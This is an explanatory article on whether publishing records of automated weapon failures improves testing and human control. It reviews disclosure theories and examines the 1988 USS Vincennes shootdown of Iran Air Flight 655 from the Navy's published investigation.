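# Public Disclosure of Automated Weapon Failures and Its Effects on Testing and Oversight

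## Automated weapons, the records of their failures, and who can read them

An automated weapon uses machines to carry out some of the steps of detecting, identifying, choosing or engaging a target. Armed forces have built such weapons since the Second World War, mostly to shoot down aircraft and missiles faster than a human crew could. Some have destroyed civilian aircraft, some have hit their own side or an ally (friendly fire, which military reports often call fratricide), and some have failed in trials. The military usually writes a record of what went wrong, which the public can sometimes read.

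Public disclosure means making a record of a weapon's failure available to anyone, whether by official release, legal order, leak or press report. Supporters expect disclosure to push armed forces towards better testing and firmer human control. Human control includes a person's authority to approve or stop an attack, and the information, skill and time to use that authority. Opponents expect disclosure to show adversaries where a weapon is weak. Both expectations are hard to check because the military has usually read a record before the public does.

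### What counts as an automated weapon

Automated weapons can use simple rules. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last line of defence. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) lists three checks the Phalanx runs on any object its radar detects: whether the object is approaching, whether its predicted path would hit the ship, and how fast it is moving. The gun fires only on objects within a preset range of speeds, which the crew can adjust.

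Narrower categories depend on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or groups of targets, that a person has selected. With a homing missile, the standard example, a pilot picks an enemy aircraft and fires, and the missile steers itself the rest of the way. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Both definitions follow the Department of Defense's policy directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Israeli Harpy, a drone that from the early 1990s could find and destroy enemy radars by itself, is arguably an early autonomous weapon system, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

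A decision-support system is software that proposes, ranks or describes targets but does not fire on them, leaving the decision to people. The best-known example is the US military's Maven system. As the policy group ARI describes it, Maven's algorithms pick out objects of interest in drone footage, and people decide what to do about them.

These distinctions are less clear in practice. The American arms maker Anduril sells a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision to attack. The drone's classification therefore depends on whether one considers its engineering or its operating procedure. Specialists say a human is "in the loop" if the weapon waits for an operator to approve each launch, and "on the loop" if it fires unless the operator stops it. The American Patriot missile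 system can work either way, depending on the threat.

The Pentagon's definition is also hard to apply to groups of targets. It allows an operator to select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank in general. Just Security points out that if the formation scatters before a swarm of drones arrives, it is unclear whether the drones may search for the tanks individually.

### Why air defences supply most of the record

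Most of what the public knows about failures concerns the guns and missiles that defend ships, bases and cities against air attack, partly because these weapons have existed for so long. Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the first automatic air defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. The Soviet S-75, which dates from 1957, was still in use when Boulanin and Verbruggen did their survey. They found that at least 89 countries had automatic air defences and that 63 of those had more than one type, but they found only three models of robotic sentry gun.

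Commanders also let automated air defenses do more than they would allow elsewhere, because a crew has little time to deliberate when an incoming missile is seconds away. The British Rapier system takes six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile. Airliners and friendly aircraft may be flying near enemy aircraft, so crews load known flight paths into the system, and many missile batteries send out an "identification, friend or foe" signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers. A correct answer identifies a friend, but no answer could mean an enemy, an airliner or a friendly jet with a broken transponder.

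This concentration on air defence limits what anyone can learn from the record. The older systems run on fixed rules, so engineers can trace a bad output to the rule that produced it. Developers train machine-learning systems on examples instead, and ARI argues that these systems' errors are much harder to predict or trace. The weapons are changing too. The Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone efforts under one headquarters, with initial capability due by 1 October 2027, according to a memo that a reporter obtained and described (Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Lessons about tired crews and confusing screens may carry over from missile batteries to large numbers of cheap drones, but lessons about software may not.

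### How automated weapons fail

The Department of Defense defines failure broadly, as an actual or perceived loss of intended function, which can be caused by coding mistakes, human error, jamming or decoys, among other things. It uses a separate term, unintended engagement, for the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. A missile that will not launch in a trial is a failure that harms nobody, while an unintended engagement can happen even when every component works.

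Four types of failure recur in the records. The simplest is a software or hardware fault, in which an error in the code or a broken part stops the machine from doing what its designers specified. Another is wrong identification, which can happen without any such fault. For example, a radar may track a friendly aircraft perfectly while the software classifies it as a hostile missile because its speed and path fit the criteria.

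In a breakdown between crew and machine, the system has the right information, but the crew misreads it, misses it or never gets it in a usable form. Before the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, its Aegis combat system had correctly shown the airliner climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The crew, under stress and expecting an attack, mistook it for a descending combat aircraft. Boulanin and Verbruggen conclude that human supervision can itself cause problems when training is poor or a display is too complicated for an emergency. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads to the opposite mistake, in which the crew trusts incorrect output.

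Bad input data can cause errors even when the machine works properly and the crew is competent. The flight plan may be out of date, someone may have entered the wrong building in a target list, or an enemy may have planted a decoy. Machine learning adds another risk, because the training data may not resemble the place where a unit uses the software. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do badly over Russia or Germany with nothing in its output to warn the operator.

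Incidents rarely fit just one type, and people argue over the label because it affects who is blamed. A manufacturer has reason to prefer a finding of crew error, while the crew's defenders have reason to blame the display. The label also influences what gets fixed, since nobody is likely to rewrite the software if an investigator attributes the incident to poor training.

### Who writes the records and who reads them

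| Record | Who writes it | Who normally reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Command investigation | An officer whom a commander appoints | Senior commanders, then other units; the public on request, with parts removed |
| Board of inquiry | A more formal body, usually a panel of officers | Senior commanders and political leaders; sometimes the public |
| Safety investigation | Military safety specialists | The service itself |
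| Operational test report | Military testers and the Pentagon's test office | Defence officials and Congress; the public sees an unrestricted version |
| Legislative audit | Auditors who work for the legislature, such as the US Government Accountability Office | Legislators and, unless the subject is secret, the public |
| Outside inquiry | UN experts, foreign investigators, reporters or rights groups | Usually anyone |
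| Leaked document | Officials writing for colleagues | Reporters first, then anyone |

Most of this paperwork is routine. Under the procedure in the Naval Justice School's *JAGMAN Investigations Handbook* (2024), a US Navy commander orders a command investigation in writing, and the investigating officer normally has 30 days to submit findings of fact, opinions and recommendations. The report then goes up the chain of command, and the Navy may turn it into "lessons learned" for the fleet.

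The type of investigation can determine who will read the report, even before anyone has interviewed a witness. If a ship-launched weapon injures someone or damages property, the navy may treat the event as an admiralty incident, and its lawyers then recommend a type of investigation. One option is a letter report, which contains no opinions or recommendations and is exempt from freedom-of-information requests. If the lawyers think a lawsuit is unlikely, they may recommend an ordinary command investigation instead, and the Naval Justice School lists a desire to disclose the report to the media or foreign governments among the possible reasons for doing so.

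The US Air Force runs two inquiries after its most serious mishaps, those that kill someone, destroy an aircraft or cause at least $2.5 million in damage. A safety board reports in about 30 days, relying partly on confidential testimony that stays inside the service. Its factual findings go to a separate accident board, whose report is public, according to Air Combat Command's *Air Force Safety and Mishap Investigations* (2025). Under the statute reproduced in OpenJurist's *10 USC 2254*, a service may have to release unclassified facts from an accident investigation before the final report, but this duty does not cover safety investigations.

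Test reports can reveal a fault before anyone fires the weapon in combat. *Title 10* of the U.S. Code defines operational testing as field testing under realistic combat conditions to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable in the hands of typical military users. This differs from checking that the weapon meets its specification. Congress created the Pentagon's test office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), in 1983. The office summarises each year's testing in a report to legislators and defence officials; the latest is the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

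Outside investigators can publish more freely but have less evidence. A 2021 UN report described attacks in Libya in which the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, was used against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously. Just Security notes that the maker disputes this. An outside panel usually cannot settle this kind of dispute, though the weapon's own logs could.

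### Secret, controlled and public

Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may read secret records. The rules are looser for controlled unclassified information, which DCSA, the Pentagon's security agency, defines as unclassified government information that an agency must or may protect, or share only within limits, under a law, regulation or government-wide policy. A reader must have a "lawful governmental purpose", which is a lower bar than need to know, according to *DOD Releases New Controlled Unclassified Information Instruction* (2020) from NDIA, an industry association. A controlled report can therefore reach another unit or a contractor's engineers but not a reporter.

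The Pentagon can withhold a document from the public even if it is unclassified. In April 2026 it approved a revised, unclassified doctrine for choosing targets but did not release it. The change became known in June through a Bloomberg report, which NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The newest edition available to the public at the time dated from 2018. Congress has closed this gap for the test office's annual report. Since 2022, if the office submits a classified or controlled version, it must also send Congress one with no limits on distribution.

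The navy redacts part of nearly every investigation that it releases to a member of the public. It removes home addresses and medical details, and normally also training records, disciplinary measures and any finding, opinion or recommendation that a reviewing commander has disapproved. Removing disapproved material matters most to anyone studying reform, because a reader who sees only the approved recommendations cannot tell what else the investigator asked for. An official release, such as a reply to a congressional inquiry, need not have the same gaps, so legislators may know more than voters do.

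### From record to change

The most direct response to a record of a failure is to fix the weapon. Designers rewrite the software or replace the part, and the Department of Defense requires further testing to make sure that the change has not weakened critical safety features. The designers need the test findings to do this, but the findings do not have to be made public. Congress requires the test office to pass safety concerns from operational tests to a major weapon's programme manager in good time.

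A service can often change its training drills and manuals faster than its hardware. It can also change the rules for human control, for instance by requiring an operator's approval before a missile battery fires, when previously it fired unless someone stopped it. Such a change may cost nothing to install, but it delays firing by seconds in combat, which is why these rules tend to be contentious.

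New test requirements affect later weapons as well as the one that failed. If a system mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile, testers can include friendly aircraft in the next trial. A bad record can also lead to a weapon losing its funding or to the end of the programme. The Pentagon cannot make a final decision to take a major weapon beyond low-rate production until Congress has received the test office's report on whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat, according to the summary of the law in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*.

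Publication can matter more for some of these decisions than for others. A programmer needs the fault data and gains little from news coverage. But funding and the rules for human control are political choices, and a public record can involve people who would otherwise have no say in them.

### Separating investigation, sharing and publication

A reform that follows a public report may have had another cause. The investigation alone may have prompted it, because the commander who ordered the inquiry learned what was wrong. The reform may also have come from internal sharing, which means giving a record to other units, designers or legislators without publishing it. A grave incident usually leads to investigation, internal sharing and publication, and an outsider tends to see only the publication.

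Dates help show whether public disclosure led to a repair. If engineers finished the repair before the report came out, the report's readers did not cause it. The Air Force's 30-day safety board exists partly so that the service can act quickly, without waiting for the public account. But commanders who expect publication may hurry a repair so that they can announce it that day, in which case the prospect of disclosure sped up the repair.

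Researchers can also compare similar failures, ideally involving the same weapon and the same sort of fault, where one record became public and the other did not, but good pairs are scarce. Records tend to come out when many people have died, when the victims are foreign, or when legislators are angry, and any of those might have forced a change without publication. Outsiders also have difficulty seeing reforms that follow secret records. Both problems make publication look more effective than it is.

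Testimony and internal memos can help show why a change was made when the dates fit more than one explanation, but officials seldom like to credit a leak, and their accounts can be too general to use. A Joint Staff spokesperson attributed the 2026 targeting doctrine to a multi-year process that drew on exercises, wargames and an assessment of future threats. NDTV could not establish whether the war in Iran had played any part. The case that disclosure leads to change would be most persuasive if a record had stayed inside the military for months without effect, a change had quickly followed its publication, and officials themselves had attributed the change to the publicity.

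## Theories of when publishing a flaw helps and when it harms

Clear cases are rare, so arguments about publishing weapon failures rely heavily on theory. Some theorists, mostly in computer security and counterterrorism, ask whether a published flaw is more useful to people who would exploit it or to those who would repair it. Others, who study accidents and democratic oversight, ask how well an organisation can learn from failures it does not disclose.

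### Swire's model

Computer specialists often say that "there is no security through obscurity," while armed forces have long warned that "loose lips sink ships." In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the American law professor Peter Swire tries to work out when each slogan is right by comparing two effects of disclosure. Disclosure can help attackers by pointing them to a weakness they would otherwise have missed. It can also help defenders by alerting more of them to the weakness and showing them how to fix it. Each effect can be small or large, which gives four cases.

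| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Little help to attackers | Public domain: publication changes little | Open source: publish |
| Much help to attackers | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: tell selected defenders |

How much attackers gain from disclosure depends largely on what they could find out for themselves. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an early draft by Swire (2001), gives the example of a pit hidden under leaves. An intruder may fall in the first time, but one who survives will walk around the pit on the next visit and can tell friends where it is. Secrecy therefore works best when attackers get few attempts, learn little from each one or cannot pass on what they learn. Few people get to study a fort's traps, because attacking a fort gets people killed. Hackers rarely face such limits. They can send thousands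 of probes at a firewall from home, and in 2001 the US military was reporting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers.

The effect of disclosure also depends on how quickly defenders can change or repair a system. If a defender moves a hidden pit every night, attackers can't use what they learned about its location in earlier attacks. A software company that can write a patch quickly may benefit from public disclosure of a flaw, even though hackers learn about it too. But Swire accepts that if defenders have already fixed everything they can, disclosing a remaining flaw only informs attackers.

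Swire's model fits records of weapon failures imperfectly, because he wrote mainly about hidden defences, and a failure record exposes a hidden weakness. A defender would like to keep a good trap secret forever, but a flaw is worth hiding only until somebody repairs it. In the meantime, the flaw can kill people on the defender's own side, a harm that Swire's matrix does not include.

The model also has no numbers, only rankings of high and low. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, objected that it is very hard to estimate how much an attacker learns from each attempt, and Swire agreed that it is often hard. A defender who guesses too low will keep relying on a secret that the enemy already has. Armed forces may be especially prone to this mistake if Swire's 2001 draft is right that government agencies, because they face no market test, tend to keep more secret about their security than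 is good for society.

### A missile battery and a drone

Swire concludes that in a setting like air defence, disclosing a flaw tends to help the attackers and not the defenders. To probe a missile battery, an attacker must fly something at it and may lose an aircraft and its crew. In Swire's example of a large air defence system, an attacker may need to destroy three of the five control centres in a particular order, but cannot discover this by testing one part of the system. Publishing this would give the enemy information it could otherwise learn only in a full attack. The army also knows who its crews are and can order them to change their procedures, so it does not need a public announcement to reach them.

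But whether disclosure helps or harms depends largely on the flaw. If a battery tends to classify friendly jets as incoming missiles, an enemy would have trouble exploiting this, except perhaps by confusing the battery further, while allied pilots urgently need to know about it. The case for secrecy is much stronger for a blind spot in the radar's coverage. Swire also advises defenders to assume in wartime that a determined enemy knows about any flaw the defenders know about. A planner who took this advice would not count on keeping even the blind spot secret for long.

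Software is easier to study than a missile battery because every copy of a weapon may run the same code. The programmer Dave Aitel argued that an attacker can run a program as many times as an attack requires. Swire replied that this is untrue of software on somebody else's machine, to which the attacker lacks continuous access (quoted in Aitel 2004, *Re: Security & Obscurity*). Swire's reply fits a guarded missile battery, but Aitel's argument applies to a cheap drone that lands intact behind enemy lines, since engineers who can extract its software can experiment on it for months. A flaw in that drone will probably not stay secret for long, which makes fast repair more important.

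Some software faults are quick to repair. Once a programmer has corrected a bad line of code and testers have checked it, the new version can go to every drone. But a machine-learning system that misidentifies vehicles in unfamiliar terrain may need new training data, and nobody can be sure in advance how much.

CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a reply to Swire from a Princeton research centre, recommends choosing carefully which secrets to rely on. Cryptographers publish their algorithms and hide only the keys, because a key is easy to change if an enemy learns it. A navy moving troops across an ocean cannot do this and has to hide the ship's route. By this standard, a classifier's blind spot is a poor secret to rely on, because the military cannot simply change it after a leak as it would a radio code.

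Automation may make it even easier for attackers to probe for weaknesses. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) presents a mathematical model that includes attackers that vary their attempts or learn from failure. In the model, small increases in the number or quality of defences can offset exponential increases in the number of independent attacks. If this result applies to weapons, several independent checks on a target would protect a drone better than keeping one check's weakness secret.

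### Who can use a published flaw

In 2019 the AI company OpenAI delayed releasing its largest GPT-2 language models because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Both the company and its critics borrowed their arguments from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn that those arguments may not transfer, because software flaws are unusually easy to fix. Developers can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it over the internet, and the patch closes the hole completely. Flaws in physical locks can be much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole master-key system.

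Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge without publication, and whether they can use it. Publication makes the most difference to attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. For defenders, they ask how many more people would start looking for a solution, whether a good one exists, and what it would cost to deploy everywhere. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and that this happens more often than with software flaws. Their main reason is that AI misuse tends to exploit social habits that are hard to change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone.

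This conclusion does not apply directly to weapon failures, because a research paper can give its readers a new capability, whereas a failure report mostly describes how somebody else's machine went wrong. It is still useful to ask whether an adversary could find the flaw without the report and whether it could exploit the flaw with it. A major power with its own radar laboratories may find a flaw by watching exercises, and a small militia may be unable to use it even with the full report. The adversaries who gain most from publication would fall in between, perhaps a regional power with good missiles but weak intelligence.

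The effect of publishing a flaw also depends on the level of detail. Shevlane and Dafoe note that a paper's ideas, code and trained models help different readers. Similarly, a finding that crews trusted their display too much is useful to anyone who trains crews, but the exact speed and altitude at which the software misclassifies an aircraft could help someone plan an attack. According to the aggregation argument, several reports that are harmless on their own may together reveal enough to do the same. Shevlane and Dafoe add that when the danger comes from a defect in the technology itself, developers can fix it before they publish. They also leave non-security benefits, such as civilian control of science, out of their calculation, so a finding that publication harms security would not settle whether to publish.

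In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) used game theory to study when a government that knows about a weakness should publish information about it that terrorists might use. They found that publication can reduce expected losses even when it makes an attack more likely, if it improves the defence enough. The case for publishing is strongest when attackers probably know about the weakness already and its owner has little incentive to fix it.

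When US regulators set new security standards for commercial nuclear plants after the attacks of September 2001, they left out some weapons considered a threat in intelligence assessments, because the industry thought defending against them was too expensive. According to Shapiro and Siegel, congressional auditors' public reports of weak defences played a key role in overcoming the industry's resistance to stricter standards.

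Shapiro and Siegel expect less benefit from publishing specific weaknesses in targets that the federal government controls, since officials can share the information internally and order repairs. Weapons would seem to belong in this group, though internal sharing works only if officials know whom to ask. The managers of a US border fingerprint system had never considered that terrorists might evade it by degrading their fingerprints, so they never consulted anyone about it. Outside researchers found the problem and a remedy using performance data that a government institute had published on its website. An army that treats friendly fire as a training problem may likewise never show its records to a specialist in display design.

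### A worked comparison

The arithmetic below is an illustration, with invented numbers that describe no real weapon. It adds to the attacker's and defender's gains the harm that a flaw can do without any enemy:

Expected loss = repair time × (exploitation rate × harm + accident rate × harm)

In a hypothetical case, an enemy attack that exploits a weapon's flaw does as much harm as an accident, counted here as one unit. If the military keeps the flaw secret, the repair takes 36 months and the enemy exploits the flaw at a rate of 2% a month. If the military publishes the flaw, public pressure shortens the repair to 12 months, but the rate of exploitation rises to 5% a month. The expected harm from exploitation alone is 36 × 0.02 = 0.72 units with secrecy and 12 × 0.05 = 0.60 units with publication.

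If the flaw also causes accidents, such as friendly fire, at a rate of 1% a month, the expected number of incidents is 36 × 0.03 = 1.08 under secrecy and 12 × 0.06 = 0.72 under publication. Publication's advantage triples, from 0.12 to 0.36, because secrecy leaves the flaw in service for two more years.

| Assumptions | Loss if secret | Loss if published |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation only | 0.72 | 0.60 |
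| Accidents added at 1% a month | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| With accidents, and 9% exploitation after publication | 1.08 | 1.20 |
| With accidents, and a 20-month repair after publication | 1.08 | 1.20 |
| With accidents, and a 12-month repair in secret | 0.36 | 0.72 |

When accidents are counted, secrecy is the better choice if publication raises exploitation above 8% a month, if the repair takes more than 18 months despite the publicity, or if the military can repair the flaw in secret in under 24 months. If the secret repair takes 12 months, secrecy does half as much harm as publication. The case for publishing therefore depends heavily on whether publicity speeds up repairs more than internal sharing would.

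An attack may do more harm than an accident. At the original rates, this does not change which choice is better, because publication leads to fewer of both. At 7% exploitation, publication leads to more attacks (0.84 against 0.72) but fewer accidents (0.12 against 0.36), so it is the better choice only if an attack does less than twice the harm of an accident.

The formula's least realistic assumption is that enemies exploit flaws at a steady rate. An adversary that learns of a flaw in peacetime might wait to exploit it until the first day of a war, when it would do the most damage. But if the enemy already knows about the flaw, as Swire advises defenders to assume in wartime, the exploitation rate might be 5% a month whether or not the flaw is published. The harm from secrecy would then be 2.16, three times the harm from publication.

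The formula also assumes immediate publication, but security researchers who find a software flaw usually warn the maker before they tell the public. If a fixed publication date alone got a weapon repaired in 12 months, and the details came out only afterwards, exploitation could stay at 2% and the loss would fall to 0.36.

### Accidents, blame and learning

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex, so that their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. His argument is a reason to doubt that testing can ever bring the accident rate to zero. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) retells Perrow's main example, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

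Moisture from a leaky seal shut down two cooling pumps. The emergency cooling could not take over because someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag for another system covered the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then stuck open, and its warning light failed too. All this happened within 13 seconds, but the operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open relief valve. Each of these faults was preventable, but nobody had predicted the combination.

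Scharre argues that autonomous weapons face a worse version of the same problem, because an enemy is trying to make them fail and rivals will not share their algorithms for a joint test. The damage depends on how long a weapon can keep failing before a person stops it. A crew that approves every shot can stop after one mistake, while an autonomous weapon might keep firing until it runs out of ammunition. Other weapons of the same type may share the fault and fail at the same time, whereas thousands of people are much less likely to all make exactly the same mistake. Scharre was reasoning largely by analogy, since such weapons generally did not exist in 2016.

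If testers cannot predict every failure, records of real accidents contain information that is hard to get any other way. Scharre credits Three Mile Island and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster with much of the later improvement in nuclear safety. But a record helps most with the fault it describes. After faulty O-ring seals destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, engineers could redesign the seals, yet falling foam insulation led to the loss of Columbia 17 years later. Someone who accepts Perrow's argument would also want accident records to decide whether the weapon is worth its risks and how much it should do without a person's approval.

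In *The Limits of Safety*, a 1993 book about close calls with American nuclear weapons, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that organisations fail to learn from accidents and near misses partly because people who fear blame have reason to report errors badly or not at all. Secrecy also keeps one part of an organisation from learning what happened in another.

Publication can reduce secrecy but increase the fear of blame. Witnesses who expect the press to quote them have reason to say less, which is why the US Air Force keeps some safety testimony confidential. A service that expects criticism may also order a narrower inquiry or leave opinions out of the report. In the worked comparison, publication would lose its whole advantage if defensiveness added more than six months to the 12-month repair. This concern is stronger for interviews than for radar recordings and software logs,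 which do not depend on a witness's candour, although a nervous service might be slower to release them.

Shapiro and Siegel cite a congressional research report on private companies that own critical infrastructure. Protection from liability makes these companies more willing to tell the government about their weaknesses but less likely to fix them. A weapons manufacturer might respond in the same way. Officials may also be cautious about publishing a weakness because they expect to be blamed if an enemy attacks it, even if publishing it was sensible on balance.

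### Secrecy now, disclosure later

The political scientist Michael Colaresi argues that democracies can keep secrets during a crisis and still hold leaders to account afterwards. In *A Boom with Review* (2012), he names three institutions that make this possible: freedom-of-information laws that cover national security, legislatures with powers of oversight, and a free press. Leaders who expect an eventual investigation have a reason to behave well, and citizens have a reason to support policies they cannot yet inspect.

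Colaresi developed the argument in a 2014 book and assembled a new dataset on these institutions in democracies. *Democracy, Transparency, and Secrecy in Crisis* (Bell and Machain, 2018) reports that he found countries with this kind of oversight spend more on their armed forces, show more support for military action and succeed more often in crises.

These findings are evidence against the idea that openness generally weakens a military, but they provide much less support for the claim that publishing failures improves weapons. Success in a crisis depends on allies, wealth and diplomacy as well as equipment, and countries with strong oversight may be better governed in other ways. The argument also depends on democracies with stronger oversight being able to act more secretly. As far as Bell and Machain knew, nobody had shown this, so they set out to test it with data on military mobilisations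 that governments had kept private.

Oversight is also hard to measure across countries. The Strategy Bridge's *Legislative Oversight Over the Armed Forces Is Overrated* (2023) found wide variation within British-style parliaments, other European parliaments and presidential systems, rather than the expected differences between them. The variation depended on how many oversight bodies a country had, what they focused on and how far the executive controlled them. Legislators also may not use the powers they have. Hernes, a former head of Norway's parliamentary oversight committee, wrote in a review of Colaresi's book that many politicians and citizens have little desire to know about covert operations.

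Another objection is that an investigation after the fact comes too late. In Good Authority's *Effective oversight of the CIA depends on Congress*, a reviewer of Colaresi's book argues that Congress needs to examine what the executive does with intelligence agencies as it happens. The objection is at least as strong for a flawed weapon still in service, because a report released ten years later cannot protect the crews and pilots who work near it now.

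## Two published Navy investigations: USS Vincennes in 1988 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

The US Navy has twice published an investigation after a cruiser using the Aegis air defence system fired on aircraft that posed no threat. In July 1988, USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. In December 2024, USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 fighter jets over the Red Sea and destroyed one, whose crew ejected and survived. Comparing the two cases cannot establish what would have happened if the Navy had kept the investigations secret, because both became public. But the dates show which changes the Navy made before publishing its findings, and the Gettysburg case shows which problems remained 36 years after Vincennes.

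### How Aegis identifies a target

Aegis combines a radar, computers, displays and missile launchers. When the radar detects an object, the computers open a track, a numbered record of its position, course, speed and height. Flight 655 became track 4131. The crew has to work out what each tracked object is.

Many of the clues come by radio. An aircraft's transponder answers the ship's "identification, friend or foe" (IFF) signal in one of several modes. Airliners answer in Mode III, but military aircraft can use that mode too. American jets now also have Mode 5, an encrypted mode that only friendly aircraft can use. Data links let ships and aircraft share what they detect. On the current one, Link 16, a friendly jet also transmits its own position and identity automatically.

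Crews can automate part of this work by entering rules. On the morning of the 1988 shootdown, one rule had the Vincennes's computers sending IFF signals once a minute to aircraft more than five nautical miles away. Another would have labelled certain high-altitude objects flying faster than 1,150 knots as "assumed enemy", but airliners fly far too slowly to trigger it. Flight 655 got its hostile label from a human instruction. The regional task force had told its ships to treat every track originating in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the report of an inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty.

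Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. Operators in the ship's combat information centre make that judgment and pass it to an air defence officer, who advises the captain. On Vincennes, only the captain and the tactical action officer had authority to release weapons. A person selected the target in both incidents, so Aegis was working as a semi-autonomous weapon.

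Gettysburg had a further safeguard. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, explains in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the system automatically sends a Mode 5 query before any missile launch. The ship cannot fire if the aircraft replies correctly, but this protects a friendly jet only if the ship receives the reply.

### The last seven minutes of Flight 655

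Vincennes had opened fire on Iranian gunboats four minutes before Flight 655 took off, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas. Iran's air force shared the airport with civilian airlines and had recently moved F-14 fighters there. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend.

| Local time | Events |
|---|---|
| 10:17 | Flight 655 takes off, and the Vincennes's radar detects it 47 nautical miles away |
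| 10:19 | Vincennes starts sending radio warnings, first on a military frequency and then on a civilian one |
| 10:20 | An operator sees a brief military transponder code, and word spreads that the aircraft is an F-14. A gun jams, and the ship turns so hard that books and equipment fall from the desks |
| 10:21 | Vincennes tells the task force commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. The commander agrees, but says to warn it first |
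| 10:22 | The aircraft passes 20 miles, climbing through 10,000 feet. The captain holds fire |
| 10:23 | Another American ship, USS Sides, gives the last warning on the civilian frequency |
| 10:24:05 | The captain turns the firing key. Two missiles leave 17 seconds later and hit the airliner 21 seconds after that |

The Navy flew the ship's data tapes to its weapons laboratory at Dahlgren, Virginia, where engineers reconstructed what the radar had detected, what each console had displayed and which buttons the operators had pressed. Fogarty's team then compared this reconstruction with the crew's testimony.

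| | The tapes | The crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Height | A steady climb to 13,500 feet | A rapid descent, by about 1,000 feet per mile |
| Transponder | A civilian code, Mode III 6760, from take-off to impact | A military code, Mode II 1100, which Iranian F-14s had used |
| Route | Inside a commercial airway, about three miles from its centre line | Off its route and moving into an attack position |

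The military code may have been a real signal from a different aircraft. The identification supervisor had set his equipment to receive replies from the distance of Bandar Abbas. This setting, called a range gate, did not follow the airliner as it flew away from the airport, so he had to move it by hand. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, and the equipment could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

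The reports of a descent are harder to explain. They came mainly from one petty officer, whose console would have shown the aircraft climbing. The testimony differed so much from the tapes that Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is certain of what is happening fails to take in evidence against it. The air defence officer passed the reports to the captain without checking the figures on his own console. The captain was watching the gunboats on one of the large shared screens, which could not show an aircraft's height in real time.

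Two senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much this mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it settled the decision, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked, and this one was closing on the ship without answering warnings. If Crowe was right, a screen that showed the correct height might not have saved the airliner.

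### What the Fogarty report blamed

The Pentagon released the report on 19 August 1988, 47 days after the shootdown. Parts of it had already leaked. ABC News reported that the ship's radar equipment had worked well, and the New York Times reported that investigators blamed the stress of a first battle (Los Angeles Times, *Human Error Reportedly Cited in Downing of Iranian Airbus*). The published version was 53 pages long (Los Angeles Times, *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*).

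The published investigation corrected some of what officials had told the public. In July, Defense Department officials had said the airliner was flying at a speed almost unheard of for an airliner at low altitude. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Questions Remain as Iran Air Probe Nears End* had already questioned that claim before the investigation was published. The tapes put the airliner's speed at about 380 knots when the missiles hit, only slightly faster than an Airbus's usual climbing speed of 350 to 370 knots.

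Fogarty found crew errors, but his superiors did not consider them culpable. Crowe wrote that Iran was mainly responsible, because it had started the gunboat fight and then let an airliner fly into it. He also wrote that Aegis had performed as designed.

The report documented problems that nobody in the combat information centre could have fixed during those seven minutes. US ships in the Gulf had only one radio for civilian frequencies. Because retuning it could take an hour, they kept it on the distress frequency and could not easily speak to air traffic controllers. They also issued warnings without making clear which aircraft they were addressing. The task force first sent its ships airline schedules five days before the shootdown.

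On 8 June, 25 days before Vincennes fired, a British Airways flight landing at Dubai obeyed an American warship's order to turn and almost hit another airliner. Dubai's air traffic controllers protested, and an American embassy apologised. The near miss was a warning that the Navy's way of challenging aircraft was unsafe for airliners.

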